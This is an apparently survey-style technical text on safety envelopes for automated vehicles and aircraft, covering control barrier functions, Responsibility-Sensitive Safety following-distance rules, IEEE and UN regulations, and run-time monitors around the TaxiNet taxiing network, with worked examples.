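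The obvious choice for h is the distance to the fence minus a margin. But the rate of change of this distance depends only on the aircraft's velocity, which no input can change instantly, so u does not appear in the condition. The car has the same difficulty if h is just its distance to the wall. A common remedy is to add the rate of change to the function:

h_e = h + ḣ/γ.

With γ = 0.1 per second, the value used in the simulations, an aircraft flying straight at the fence is in effect subject to another headway rule. It must stay at least ten seconds of flight from the margin, which is about 1.6 km at 161 m/s.

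The extended function worked when another aircraft approached from the right, and the simulated aircraft accelerated and climbed out of the way. But in front of a geofence, the filter slowed the aircraft until it stopped in mid-air. The filter could not turn the aircraft away because an aircraft has to roll before it can turn, and the roll rate does not appear in the derivative of h_e. Stopping satisfied the proof's conditions because the model allows flight at zero speed.

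Molnar and colleagues corrected this by first computing a safe turn rate and then subtracting a penalty for the difference between that rate and the actual one. The roll rate now affects the function, so the filter can command a roll. In a combined test, the aircraft climbed and turned left to avoid traffic, then turned right and flew along the fence. A third design computed a safe velocity and had the existing flight controller track it. This design was simpler and kept the aircraft safe, but it needed larger control inputs.

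The proofs assume unlimited inputs, so Molnar and colleagues tuned the filters until the commands stayed within reasonable limits in simulation. They also tested the second design on a detailed model of the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, with a neural network as its flight controller. The filter avoided the other aircraft, but they again had to tune it to respect limits on quantities such as the angle of attack. They left flight tests to future work, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) has since applied control barrier functions to the VISTA itself.

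### Ground collision without nuisance activations

A gradual intervention is comfortable in a car, but a fighter pilot may find it a nuisance because it starts while there is still time to act. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, therefore tried to make the filter intervene late and hard. Their h is the aircraft's height above the terrain minus a buffer of 100 m. The pitch rate first appears in its second derivative, so they require

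ḧ + k₂ḣ + k₁h ≥ 0.

The gains satisfy k₁ = k₂²/4, which lets h approach zero as quickly as possible without oscillating. The best gains depend on the dive, so in flight the aircraft looks up values computed beforehand for different bank angles, pitch angles and speeds. A second filter limits the angle of attack and the g-load to satisfy Auto GCAS's "do no harm" requirement.

Altunkaya and Özkol define a nuisance-free intervention as "timely and aggressive". It is timely if the lowest point of the recovery just touches the buffer, and aggressive if at least one control input stays at its permitted maximum until that point. They tested the design in 850 simulated dives over flat ground, with random starting heights between 1,000 and 5,000 m. The aircraft avoided hitting the ground in 849 of them. Its lowest height averaged 100 m, equal to the buffer. They also compared the shape of each pitch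 command with an ideal one and judged the match satisfactory.

In the one crash, the aircraft started at 1,121 m, flying at 330 m/s, pitched 65° down and banked 97°. It pulled 9 g for about six seconds. By the height-loss formula used for the Arizona dive, a 9 g pull-up takes about 770 m. That leaves 350 m, or less than 1.2 seconds of descent, to roll level and build up to 9 g. The aircraft was probably outside the safe set from the start, so no filter could have saved it.

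The test is less convincing on nuisance activations because every simulated aircraft was diving at the ground with no pilot input and needed a recovery. The runs can show whether the system intervened too early, but not how often it would activate during ordinary low flying. Hook and colleagues used thousands of hours of recorded flights to determine how often the Cessna system would do so.

The definition also differs from the one behind the F-16's system. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt it was necessary. From the results, the designers counted an activation as nuisance-free if waiting another 1.5 seconds would have led to a crash. An aircraft descending at 300 m/s in a steep dive would cross a 100 m buffer in a third of a second, so an intervention that just touches the buffer easily meets the 1.5-second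 criterion. In a 10° dive at 200 m/s, crossing the same buffer would take 2.9 seconds. The intervention is still timely by Altunkaya and Özkol's definition, but too early by the 1.5-second criterion.

### Finding a valid function

The filter is easy to compute once engineers have a valid h. Finding one is the main difficulty, because the vehicle's limited inputs must be able to satisfy the condition at every state in the set:

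max over u in U of ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x) whenever h(x) ≥ 0.

The plain headway rule fails this test at high closing speeds. If the quadratic program has no solution, engineers can cap the command at the actuator's limit or relax the safety condition, but Molnar and colleagues note that either choice loses the formal guarantee.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) presents software that builds safety filters and computes the necessary derivatives automatically, which removes tedious and error-prone work. But for a filter with an explicit safe set, the user still has to supply constraints that are already control invariant, which is the hardest part of the design.

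The Hamilton–Jacobi method can compute such a set, but only for systems with up to about six variables. Sum-of-squares optimisation can handle more, but it becomes harder when the controller is also unknown, because the controller's coefficients then multiply those of h and the problem is no longer convex. Engineers can alternate between fixing the controller to solve for h and fixing h to solve for the controller, but this is not guaranteed to find the largest set.

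They can also avoid the formula by using an implicit safe set, so that the filter permits an input only if the simulated backup manoeuvre still succeeds afterwards. Molnar and colleagues propose this method for respecting an aircraft's input limits, but expect that finding suitable backup manoeuvres will take considerable research.

Constraints that are each valid alone can also conflict. For example, avoiding another aircraft may require a left turn while a geofence requires a right turn. Molnar and colleagues combine their constraints into one function that never exceeds the smallest of them. With three constraints and the settings they use, the function can be up to 157 m below the smallest constraint, which is conservative but excludes some safe airspace. Combining the constraints does not guarantee that there is a permitted manoeuvre that satisfies them all. The general conditions under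 which such a combination is valid remain an open problem.

### What learned barrier functions can guarantee

Engineers can also train a neural network to act as h by sampling states, checking the barrier conditions at each one and adjusting the network wherever they fail. This avoids both the grid and the restriction to polynomials. But as with DeepReach, training does not guarantee that the conditions hold at states it did not sample, and if they fail on even a small part of the boundary, the vehicle may be able to leave the set.

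*Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2019) accepts a weaker, statistical guarantee. It computes barrier certificates by linear programming and states their reliability as an error probability and a confidence. For convex problems of this kind, a standard bound on the number of random samples needed is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + k),

where ε is the permitted share of violations, δ the chance that the guarantee is wrong, and k the number of coefficients to find. A degree-four polynomial in two variables has 15 coefficients. With ε = 0.01 and δ = one in a million, about 5,800 samples are enough. The bound does not apply to ordinary neural network training, which is not convex, so engineers have to test a trained network on fresh samples.

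Even then, a violation rate of 1 percent among states does not mean that 1 percent of journeys end in a crash, because a vehicle passes through many states and its controller may keep bringing it back to the few where the condition fails. The rate also depends on how the engineers sampled the states, and the sample may not resemble the states the vehicle meets in use.

A learned function can provide the full guarantee if a separate program proves the conditions for every state, using methods like those that checked the ACAS Xu networks. When the program finds a state that violates the conditions, engineers can add it to the training data and retrain. Once the program proves the conditions, the function is as reliable as one derived by hand, because the proof does not depend on how the function was found. In practice, the check limits the size of the network and the number of variables.

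## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for road vehicles

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that require an automated car to cope with every move other drivers might reasonably make, but not every move they could physically make. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published the rules in 2017. The best known sets a minimum following distance, assuming that the car ahead may brake suddenly, up to a stated limit. The cruise control calculation in the previous section assumed that the car ahead doesn't brake.

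### Why a car cannot be safe against every driver

Cars in neighbouring lanes pass within a metre or two of each other, so they cannot rely on distance as an aircraft can when it starts far enough from a hostile pilot to stay clear. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a motorway with others in front, behind and on both sides. If a neighbour swerves into it, its driver cannot prevent the crash, and a car can avoid all such situations only by staying parked.

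Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also reject the usual alternative of showing by test driving that the car rarely crashes. Human drivers cause about one death per million hours of driving, and they think society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Confirming such a rate would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software. A simulator doesn't solve this problem, because even if its crash rate is accurate for one version of the software, the next version may confuse human drivers in a way the simulator does not model.

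Their own answer comes from tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. It imposes a duty of care, meaning that people must take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. RSS turns one interpretation of this duty into mathematics. The interpretation should match how people understand the law, allow the car to drive without blocking traffic, and be simple enough for engineers to prove that a car follows it. It formalises five rules:

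1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the car ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Don't force your way through when another driver fails to yield, even if you have priority.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent a crash whenever you can do so without causing a different one.

### The following distance

For the first rule, the state consists of the gap between two cars, the rear car's speed v_r and the front car's speed v_f. RSS adds four assumptions. The rear car takes a response time ρ to start braking, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or more, while the front car never brakes harder than B. The minimum safe gap is

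d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B}.

The first term is the distance the rear car covers during the response time at its present speed. The second is the extra distance it covers if it accelerates throughout that time, and the third is its stopping distance from the resulting higher speed. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance, because the front car also moves forward while it brakes. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

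Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 1 s, the rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s² during it, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 30 + 1.5 = 31.5 m before it starts to brake and is then moving at 33 m/s. The front car stops after 900/16, or about 56 m. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more, it needs up to 1,089/8, or about 136 m, to stop, and the gap must be

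31.5 + 136.1 − 56.3 ≈ 111 m.

If it brakes at 6 m/s² or more, it needs at most about 91 m to stop, and the gap falls to 66 m.

### The proper response and the proof

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d_min. The rear car must then respond properly. For up to ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than a, and after that it must brake at b or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still too small, it must not start again.

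Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as that car never reverses or brakes harder than B. The proof divides the journey into episodes:

- Each episode starts with a safe gap. No collision can happen while the gap remains safe.
- If the gap becomes unsafe, it equals d_min at that moment, which is just enough for the worst response the rule permits. The rear car therefore either restores a safe gap or stops without hitting anything.
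- If it stops, it waits until the gap is safe before driving on. In both cases the next episode starts with a safe gap, and the same reasoning applies.

The computer only has to check present speeds and distances. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the method, stresses that this check guarantees future safety, and that any such guarantee requires assumptions about other vehicles. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the rule for following another vehicle in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover used on ACAS X, and proved that no collisions occur. It also translated the model into Python to test it in simulation.

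In heavy traffic, the car applies the rule to each neighbour separately. Every dangerous gap ahead puts an upper limit on its acceleration, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to keep the requirements compatible in this way. If a car also had to speed up whenever another vehicle approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with its duty to brake for the car ahead. An aircraft can face such a conflict when it must turn left to avoid traffic and right to avoid a geofence.

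A similar rule covers sideways movement. It assumes that two neighbouring cars drift towards each other during the response time and then correct. If each drifts from rest at 0.2 m/s² for one second and then corrects at 0.8 m/s², each moves 12.5 cm, so they need 25 cm between them plus a small margin for ordinary weaving. A situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car that was safely behind another must brake, and one that was safely alongside must stop moving sideways.

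### How the assumptions change the gap

The table shows the gap for two cars at 30 m/s when one assumption in the worked example changes at a time.

| Assumption | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 111 m | 66 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 83 m | 42 m |
| No acceleration during the response | 86 m | 49 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 123 m | 77 m |
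| Front car may stop instantly | 168 m | 122 m |

All ten gaps come from the same formula, so two engineers who accept the proof can still calculate gaps that differ by more than 100 m. The choice of gap also affects road capacity. With cars 5 m long, a lane carries about 930 cars an hour at a gap of 111 m and about 1,520 at 66 m. The two-second rule that many drivers learn gives a gap of 60 m, which is shorter than either.

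Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high limit on the front car's braking covers more real emergencies but makes the car behind drive more defensively. With no limit, the car behind would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. They argue that regulators should set the values, since these determine what every driver may assume about the others. They also suggest different values for robotic and human drivers, because a computer usually responds faster.

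Without official values, researchers choose their own. *SafeCast* (2025), a method for predicting how surrounding traffic will move, uses a response time of 0.8 s on highways. In the worked example with braking at 6 m/s², changing only the response time to 0.8 s shortens the gap from 66 to 56 m.

### Who is to blame

RSS replaces the failure set "any collision" with "a collision that this car helped cause". If two cars collide and one of them did not respond properly, that car is responsible. In a rear-end crash this is usually the rear car, but a car that rolls backwards down a hill into the one behind it is at fault.

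The parameter values therefore also determine who is to blame for a crash. Suppose the rear car keeps exactly the 66 m required in the example, and the front driver brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. The front car stops after 45 m, so the rear car has 111 m to stop. If the rear car accelerates throughout the response time and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 122 m and hits the front car at about 12 m/s. With the limit set at 8 m/s², the front driver is at fault for braking too hard. If the regulator had set the limit at 10 m/s², the rear car would have had to keep 77 m and would be at fault instead.

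The fifth rule requires the automated car to brake or swerve to avoid a collision even when another driver is at fault, provided it can do so without endangering anyone else. Unlike the following-distance rule, this one has no proof that it will prevent a collision, since an escape may not exist. If every car complied with RSS, there would be no collisions. When others don't comply, RSS guarantees only that the automated car will not cause a collision, so its passengers may still be in a crash that someone else causes.

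### Ice, hills and worn brakes

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined what a car would need to know to use the formula on a real road. The work was part of a joint project to check and improve RSS. Intel funded it and employed Weast, so the paper is closer to a review by partners than to a critique by opponents, but it still found serious difficulties.

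The original formula for the minimum following distance misses a case. Its proof compares where the two cars come to rest, which is enough if the front car can brake harder than the rear one. If the rear car can brake harder, the cars may touch while both are still moving, even though the rear car would have stopped further back. For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s when the front car brakes at 0.3 g. The rear car accelerates at 0.3 g during its 0.5 s response time, then brakes at 1 g. The original formula gives a minimum distance of zero. Koopman and colleagues added a term for this case, which raises the distance to 1.4 m.

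The braking rates are harder to correct, because they depend on the tyres, the road and the condition of the brakes:

- **Friction.** Ice, water and gravel reduce grip, while some tyres grip so well that a car can brake harder than 1 g. A proof can't assume an upper limit on the front car's braking without restricting which tyres people may fit.
- **Slope.** On a downhill road, gravity works against the brakes. If the coefficient of friction is 0.1, as it can be on ice, a slope of 10 percent cancels the braking force completely and the car doesn't slow down at all.
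- **Curves.** Tyres use the same grip for turning and braking. A car that could brake at 8 m/s² on a straight road, and uses 4.8 m/s² of that to follow a bend, has only 6.4 m/s² left.
- **Wear and heat.** Overheated, wet or worn brakes are weaker than the car's computer may expect.

The two cars may also face different road conditions. The lead car may brake on a strip that traffic has cleared of snow while the rear car, slightly to one side, slides on ice. Other events violate the assumptions outright, such as a boulder falling in front of the lead car and stopping it faster than any brakes could.

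Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum following gap under RSS for two cars travelling at 25 m/s. The gap is about 41 m if the rear car can brake at 0.6 to 1 g and the front car at 0.7 to 1 g. It grows to 695 m if the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 to 0.1 g. A gap long enough for ice would be impractical on a dry road.

Their remedy is to divide the conditions in which a car may drive into many small sets, which they call micro-operational design domains. One might be flat, dry road at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another a steep, icy hill. Engineers prove the car safe for the worst case within each set, and the car selects the set that matches its surroundings. It can also act on hints, for instance by slowing down before a bridge when the temperature is near freezing, even if its sensors have not detected ice.

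Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already allowed for different parameters on wet roads, ice and snow, so one set of numbers need not suit every road. But the car still has to know which kind of road it is on. Koopman and colleagues concede that their scheme might seem to be "just shuffling uncertainty around". They reply that it separates what engineers can prove, safety within a set, from what remains a matter of probability, whether the car has chosen the right set. That separation is useful, but it does not make the choice more reliable. A car that mistakes ice for dry road will keep a gap of 41 m when it needs 695 m, and its safety proof will not apply to the ice. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of switching between sets to future work.

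### What IEEE 2846 fixes and leaves open

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846-2022, a standard on assumptions in models of safe driving. It applies to any model that relies on assumptions about other road users, and it doesn't prescribe RSS. Weast chaired the working group for more than two years. When he stepped down, Francesca Favaro of the robotaxi company Waymo became acting chair (IEEE, 2022).

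For each of several common situations, the standard lists the quantities for which designers must assume a limit. Slides from the working group, which IEEE (2022) released shortly before publication, show these as symbols without numbers. For a car following another, the only required assumption is

β(t) ≤ β_max,

where β is the front vehicle's braking rate. Designers must choose some β_max, but the standard does not say whether it should be 8 or 10 m/s². If another car is following the automated one, they must also assume limits on that car's acceleration, response time and weakest braking. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the limits include walking speed and how quickly the person can change direction.

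When the automated car is the one behind, the difference between 111 and 66 m in the worked example comes from that car's own braking. The standard's requirements don't cover this difference because they apply only to what designers assume about other road users.

Each limit must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the standard defines as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. This definition leaves a lot of room for disagreement. The working group reviewed 30 technical documents and found maximum pedestrian speeds ranging from 1.8 m/s for walking to 12.4 m/s for running, about the top speed of a world-record sprinter. A car designed to assume that any pedestrian at the kerb could run at 12.4 m/s would have to drive extremely slowly in town.

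The slides cite only two regulatory precedents. A German rule let designers assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a UN rule on lane keeping classed braking above 5 m/s² by the automated car itself as an emergency manoeuvre. A later IEEE guide, 3321-2024, describes approaches for identifying and validating values in particular situations. IEEE states that compliance with the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. It also excludes errors of perception and prediction from the standard's scope, so the standard does not address much of the uncertainty that worried Koopman and colleagues.

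#### Values from recorded traffic

Researchers can use recorded traffic to test whether drivers stay within the limits the formula assumes, but not to test the formula itself, which follows from its assumptions by arithmetic. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen to assign values to the standard's symbols. The recordings covered almost three hours and included 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. For each situation and type of road user, the researchers set the limit at the highest value they observed.

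Some of the results show that this method is fragile. In the 73 cases where a car drove alongside a cyclist, the highest sideways speed recorded for a cyclist was 0.0 m/s. A designer who adopted that limit would assume that cyclists never swerve. More recordings can only raise a maximum, so a limit taken from three hours on one campus is probably too low for a car that will drive for years in many cities. The recordings also contained no information about response times, and Certad and colleagues left them out, although halving the response time shortens the gap in the worked example by more than 20 m.

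### Careful drivers in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control a car's speed within its lane. The original version covered speeds up to 60 km/h and, unlike the IEEE standard, gave numerical values. The text on the legal research site Lexploria requires a gap of 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h, rising to 1.6 s, or 26.7 m, at 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, RSS would require 33 m under the assumptions of the worked example with braking at 6 m/s². The regulation's gap would satisfy RSS only if the car responded within slightly less than 0.8 s.

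For situations without a specific rule, the regulation requires the system to avoid danger at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Its annexes make this testable by describing such a driver with computer models. According to the 2021 version in the EU's official journal, the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union (2021), a careful driver with a gap of 2.0 s can avoid a collision if the car ahead suddenly brakes at 1 g or less. At 60 km/h and with the same gap, a driver who took one second to respond without accelerating would have to brake at about 4.5 m/s² to avoid hitting a car braking at 1 g.

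In June 2022 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted amendments that raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, as recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). The amended regulation has two driver models. One, from Japanese experts, waits for a fixed reaction time and then brakes fully. The other, the fuzzy safety model, brakes gently as a risk develops and harder as it grows, to imitate a driver who anticipates trouble.

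Driver models separate crashes that an automated car should have prevented from those it could only have made less severe. As an illustration, suppose another car cuts in while travelling 10 m/s slower, and the model driver takes 1 s to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². The gap shrinks by 10 m during the response and another 6.25 m during braking, so a crash is preventable if the car cuts in 20 m ahead but not if it cuts in 15 m ahead. Under RSS, responsibility depends first on the conduct of the car that cut in. If the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s² or more, the other car should have left a gap of about 97 m. It would therefore be responsible for a crash in either case, although the rear car would still have to avoid one if it could.

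#### A test on 38 near-crashes

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* compared the two UN models with real drivers in 38 dangerous cut-ins from SHRP2, an American study that recorded ordinary people driving. Simulations replaced each human driver with each model. One model generally braked later than the humans and crashed in three of the near-crashes. Used as a benchmark, it would have classed those three crashes as unpreventable, even though ordinary drivers had prevented them.

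The sample somewhat favours the human drivers, because a near-crash is by definition a case in which the driver avoided a crash. If it had included actual crashes, the models might have avoided some that the drivers did not. But a competent and careful driver should at least be able to avoid the crashes that these drivers avoided.

Evidence on RSS comes largely from proofs and simulations. Certad and colleagues cite a study that varied the RSS parameters in a driving simulator and found that assertive settings gave the most useful driving while staying within the safety limits. That result covers only the behaviour of other drivers that the simulator reproduces. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues identified this same weakness in using simulation as evidence.

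### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the same UN forum adopted rules for driverless vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation on which countries can base national law.

The new rules rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposed Global Technical Regulation, *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, document a safety case for the entire driving task, and monitor and report on the vehicles after release. None of these duties itself specifies a following distance or a limit on how hard the car ahead may brake.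 Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

A manufacturer could use RSS as part of such a case, but it would have to justify its choice of 4 or 6 m/s² to the approval authority. Two manufacturers might defend different values, and their cars would then keep different distances on the same road. This gives engineers more freedom than the fixed gaps of Regulation 157, but it does not provide the common set of assumptions that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted in 2017 for every driver, human or robotic, to rely on.

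## Envelopes around learned controllers

The following-distance rules for road vehicles assume that the gap to the car ahead is known. If a neural network estimates that gap from camera images and gets it wrong, the vehicle can crash even though the envelope is correct. Two programmes run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested envelopes around neural networks in aircraft. In one, a Boeing network called TaxiNet helped steer an aircraft on the ground by estimating its position from images. In the other, learned controllers, called agents, flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights.

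### TaxiNet and the distance from the centreline

Boeing developed TaxiNet as a prototype for DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which sought ways to show that vehicles with learned components are safe. A camera on the aircraft's right wing photographs the runway ahead. From each image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering command.

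Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, report that Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) instead uses 2 m, on the grounds that an aircraft close to the centreline is less likely to veer off the side. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, use 8 m, the distance to the edge of the taxiway, and add a limit of 35° on the heading.

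As with the car and the wall, an aircraft inside the limit may already be unable to stay there. Suppose it is y metres from the centreline and heading away from it at an angle θ. If it brakes at a rate a from speed v without steering, it rolls another v²/2a metres and drifts sideways by sin θ times that distance. It therefore stops within a limit L if

y + (v²/2a) sin θ ≤ L.

In one example, the lateral limit L is 8 m, the aircraft's lateral offset y is 7 m, its heading error θ is 10° and its braking deceleration a is 2 m/s². At 5 m/s, the aircraft drifts another 1.09 m sideways before stopping and ends up just off the taxiway. At 2.5 m/s, it drifts only 0.27 m and stays on.

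The formula needs the true distance y. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that TaxiNet's estimate of y was wrong by an average of 1.2 m on 11,108 test images, which is most of Boeing's 1.5 m allowance. An envelope that used this estimate would have the same position error.

### Failures in morning light and afternoon shadow

Boeing gave TaxiNet to Fremont's team at Berkeley without saying which images it had used for training. The team ran more than 4,000 simulations of 30 seconds each, varying the starting position, time of day, clouds and rain. The aircraft could start up to 8 m from the centreline, but had to come within 1.5 m of it in ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2 percent of the runs and left the runway in 9.1 percent.

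TaxiNet performed consistently badly in the dim light of early morning and erratically on clear, bright afternoons. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. The aircraft also veered off where a second runway crossed the first and interrupted the painted lines.

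The researchers then reran the failed cases using the true position instead of the network's estimate, and the aircraft met the requirement every time. The steering controller was therefore adequate, and the failures came from perception.

Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 82 percent. The best version was trained with extra images from the crossing and the start of the runway. It succeeded in 86 percent of runs and left the runway in 0.5 percent, but it performed worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues call a 14 percent failure rate "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", though Boeing never intended to deploy the prototype.

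### The Collins monitors

A team led by Collins Aerospace built a run-time assurance system around the TaxiNet network, which it left unchanged. The system, described in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), is meant to keep the aircraft on the pavement and avoid unnecessary stops on the runway. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using TaxiNet, and a fourth checks the network's input.

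| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | adds up the velocity measured by satellite navigation | preferred |
| Computer vision | finds the centreline by conventional edge and pattern detection | when GPS is missing or less accurate; also corrects the GPS position |
| Inertial | adds up measured accelerations | when both of the others are unavailable |
| Confidence | checks whether the image resembles the training data | to help the aircraft resume after an intervention |

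A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A second program, the contingency manager, predicts where the aircraft would stop and commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance, as in the calculation above, and gives the network time to produce a better estimate. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, together with proofs that they are correct.

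The inertial monitor can bridge only short gaps because its errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration, for example, shifts the estimated position by 0.5 m after ten seconds and by 18 m after a minute.

To test the system, the team deliberately trained the network badly. They ran one simulation at four in the afternoon with a network trained only on morning images, and another at noon with a network trained only on afternoon images. The monitors intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer presents these as demonstrations and gives no failure rate. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that Boeing and its partners, including the Berkeley and Collins teams, also tested their methods on a small aircraft, which steered around an obstacle and stopped when the camera feed was noisy or obscured.

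The guarantee requires an accurate monitor and brakes that work as modelled but, as in other run-time assurance systems, it doesn't depend on the network. Engineers can allow for a monitor error of up to 1 m by reducing the 8 m limit to 7 m. Testing would have to show whether the monitors are that accurate and how often a bad network would stop the aircraft.

Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. A runway is a favourable case because it has a painted line and an open view of the sky. But a GPS signal good enough to supervise the steering could probably also be used to steer. The network is most useful where GPS fails, and there the best remaining monitor, like the network, relies on camera images.

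### The perception gap

Engineers can write the limit on TaxiNet's aircraft as a single number, but there is no formula for which images correspond to a distance of 1.5 m. This is the perception gap. The ACAS Xu networks don't have this gap because their inputs are already distances, angles and speeds. TaxiNet's input is a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and the same position produces different images at noon and at four o'clock.

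Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, point out that a specification would have to define "all images in pixel space that look like a runway". Even at 8 × 16 pixels with 256 shades of grey, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images. Nearly all of them are noise, for which no estimate is correct, so no proof can cover every image, and someone has to decide which ones the specification should include.

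Aviation engineers have so far treated this as a reason to keep such networks out of the most critical functions. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Cofer argues that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could be certified first. He expects networks that process images to remain a problem wherever regulators require the highest assurance.

#### Image generators

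Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates runway images. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading and two numbers that vary the picture in ways such as changing which part of a painted dash is visible. Connecting the generator to the controller gives one network that turns these four inputs into a steering command, and existing tools can check such a network over whole ranges of inputs. The researchers proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre for every image that the generator can produce.

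The proof applies to a real aircraft only if the generator can produce everything the camera might record. Katz and colleagues tested this by measuring how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could make. But their 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed a single 200 m stretch of runway. Nothing in those images would train the generator to produce a crossing runway or an unfamiliar shadow.

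They also had to simplify the problem. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that they shrank the colour images to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels and replaced their first generator with a smaller network that imitates it.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) built a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so engineers can state the range of conditions a proof covers. Its runway images were closer to the simulator's than those of the earlier generators, but they ran their new proofs on a different task, a car that uses a camera to brake for an obstacle.

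They divided the car's starting distances of up to 60 m and speeds of up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. With an older greyscale generator, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38 percent of the cells undecided. With their own colour generator, they have decided just over 80 percent of the cells so far.

The simulated car can brake at up to 7.9 m/s², so the stopping-distance formula implies that about 32 percent of the starting states are too close and too fast for any controller to stop in time. Akinwande and colleagues found failures in 35 percent of the cells, so the network probably caused few of them. This comparison is possible because the safe set follows from physics and doesn't depend on the camera. It is less clear whether a real camera would give the same result, since they trained on simulated images and acknowledge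 that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a camera.

#### Statistical bounds

Păsăreanu and colleagues left images out of the model and counted the network's errors instead. They grouped the aircraft's positions and headings into a few bands. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes a version with five position bands, each 3.2 m wide, and three heading bands. For each true band, the researchers used the 11,108 test images to estimate how often the network reports each possible band.

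The network made frequent errors. When the aircraft pointed well to one particular side, the network reported the correct heading band 51.6 percent of the time and "roughly straight" 37.7 percent of the time. The researchers put these frequencies into a model of the aircraft's motion and used a program to calculate the probability that the aircraft would ever leave the taxiway or turn too far. They also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images.

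They then added a check that accepts only images on which the network is likely to be accurate. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures it stops or goes to a safe state. About 82 percent of the test images passed. If failures were independent, three in a row would occur 0.6 percent of the time.

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are representative and that conditions don't change. Their model also draws a new error at each step. Under the model, the probability that the network mistakes the turned aircraft for a straight one five times in a row is 0.8 percent. But if a shadow causes the mistake, the network may repeat it for as long as the shadow stays in the picture, which can be all afternoon.

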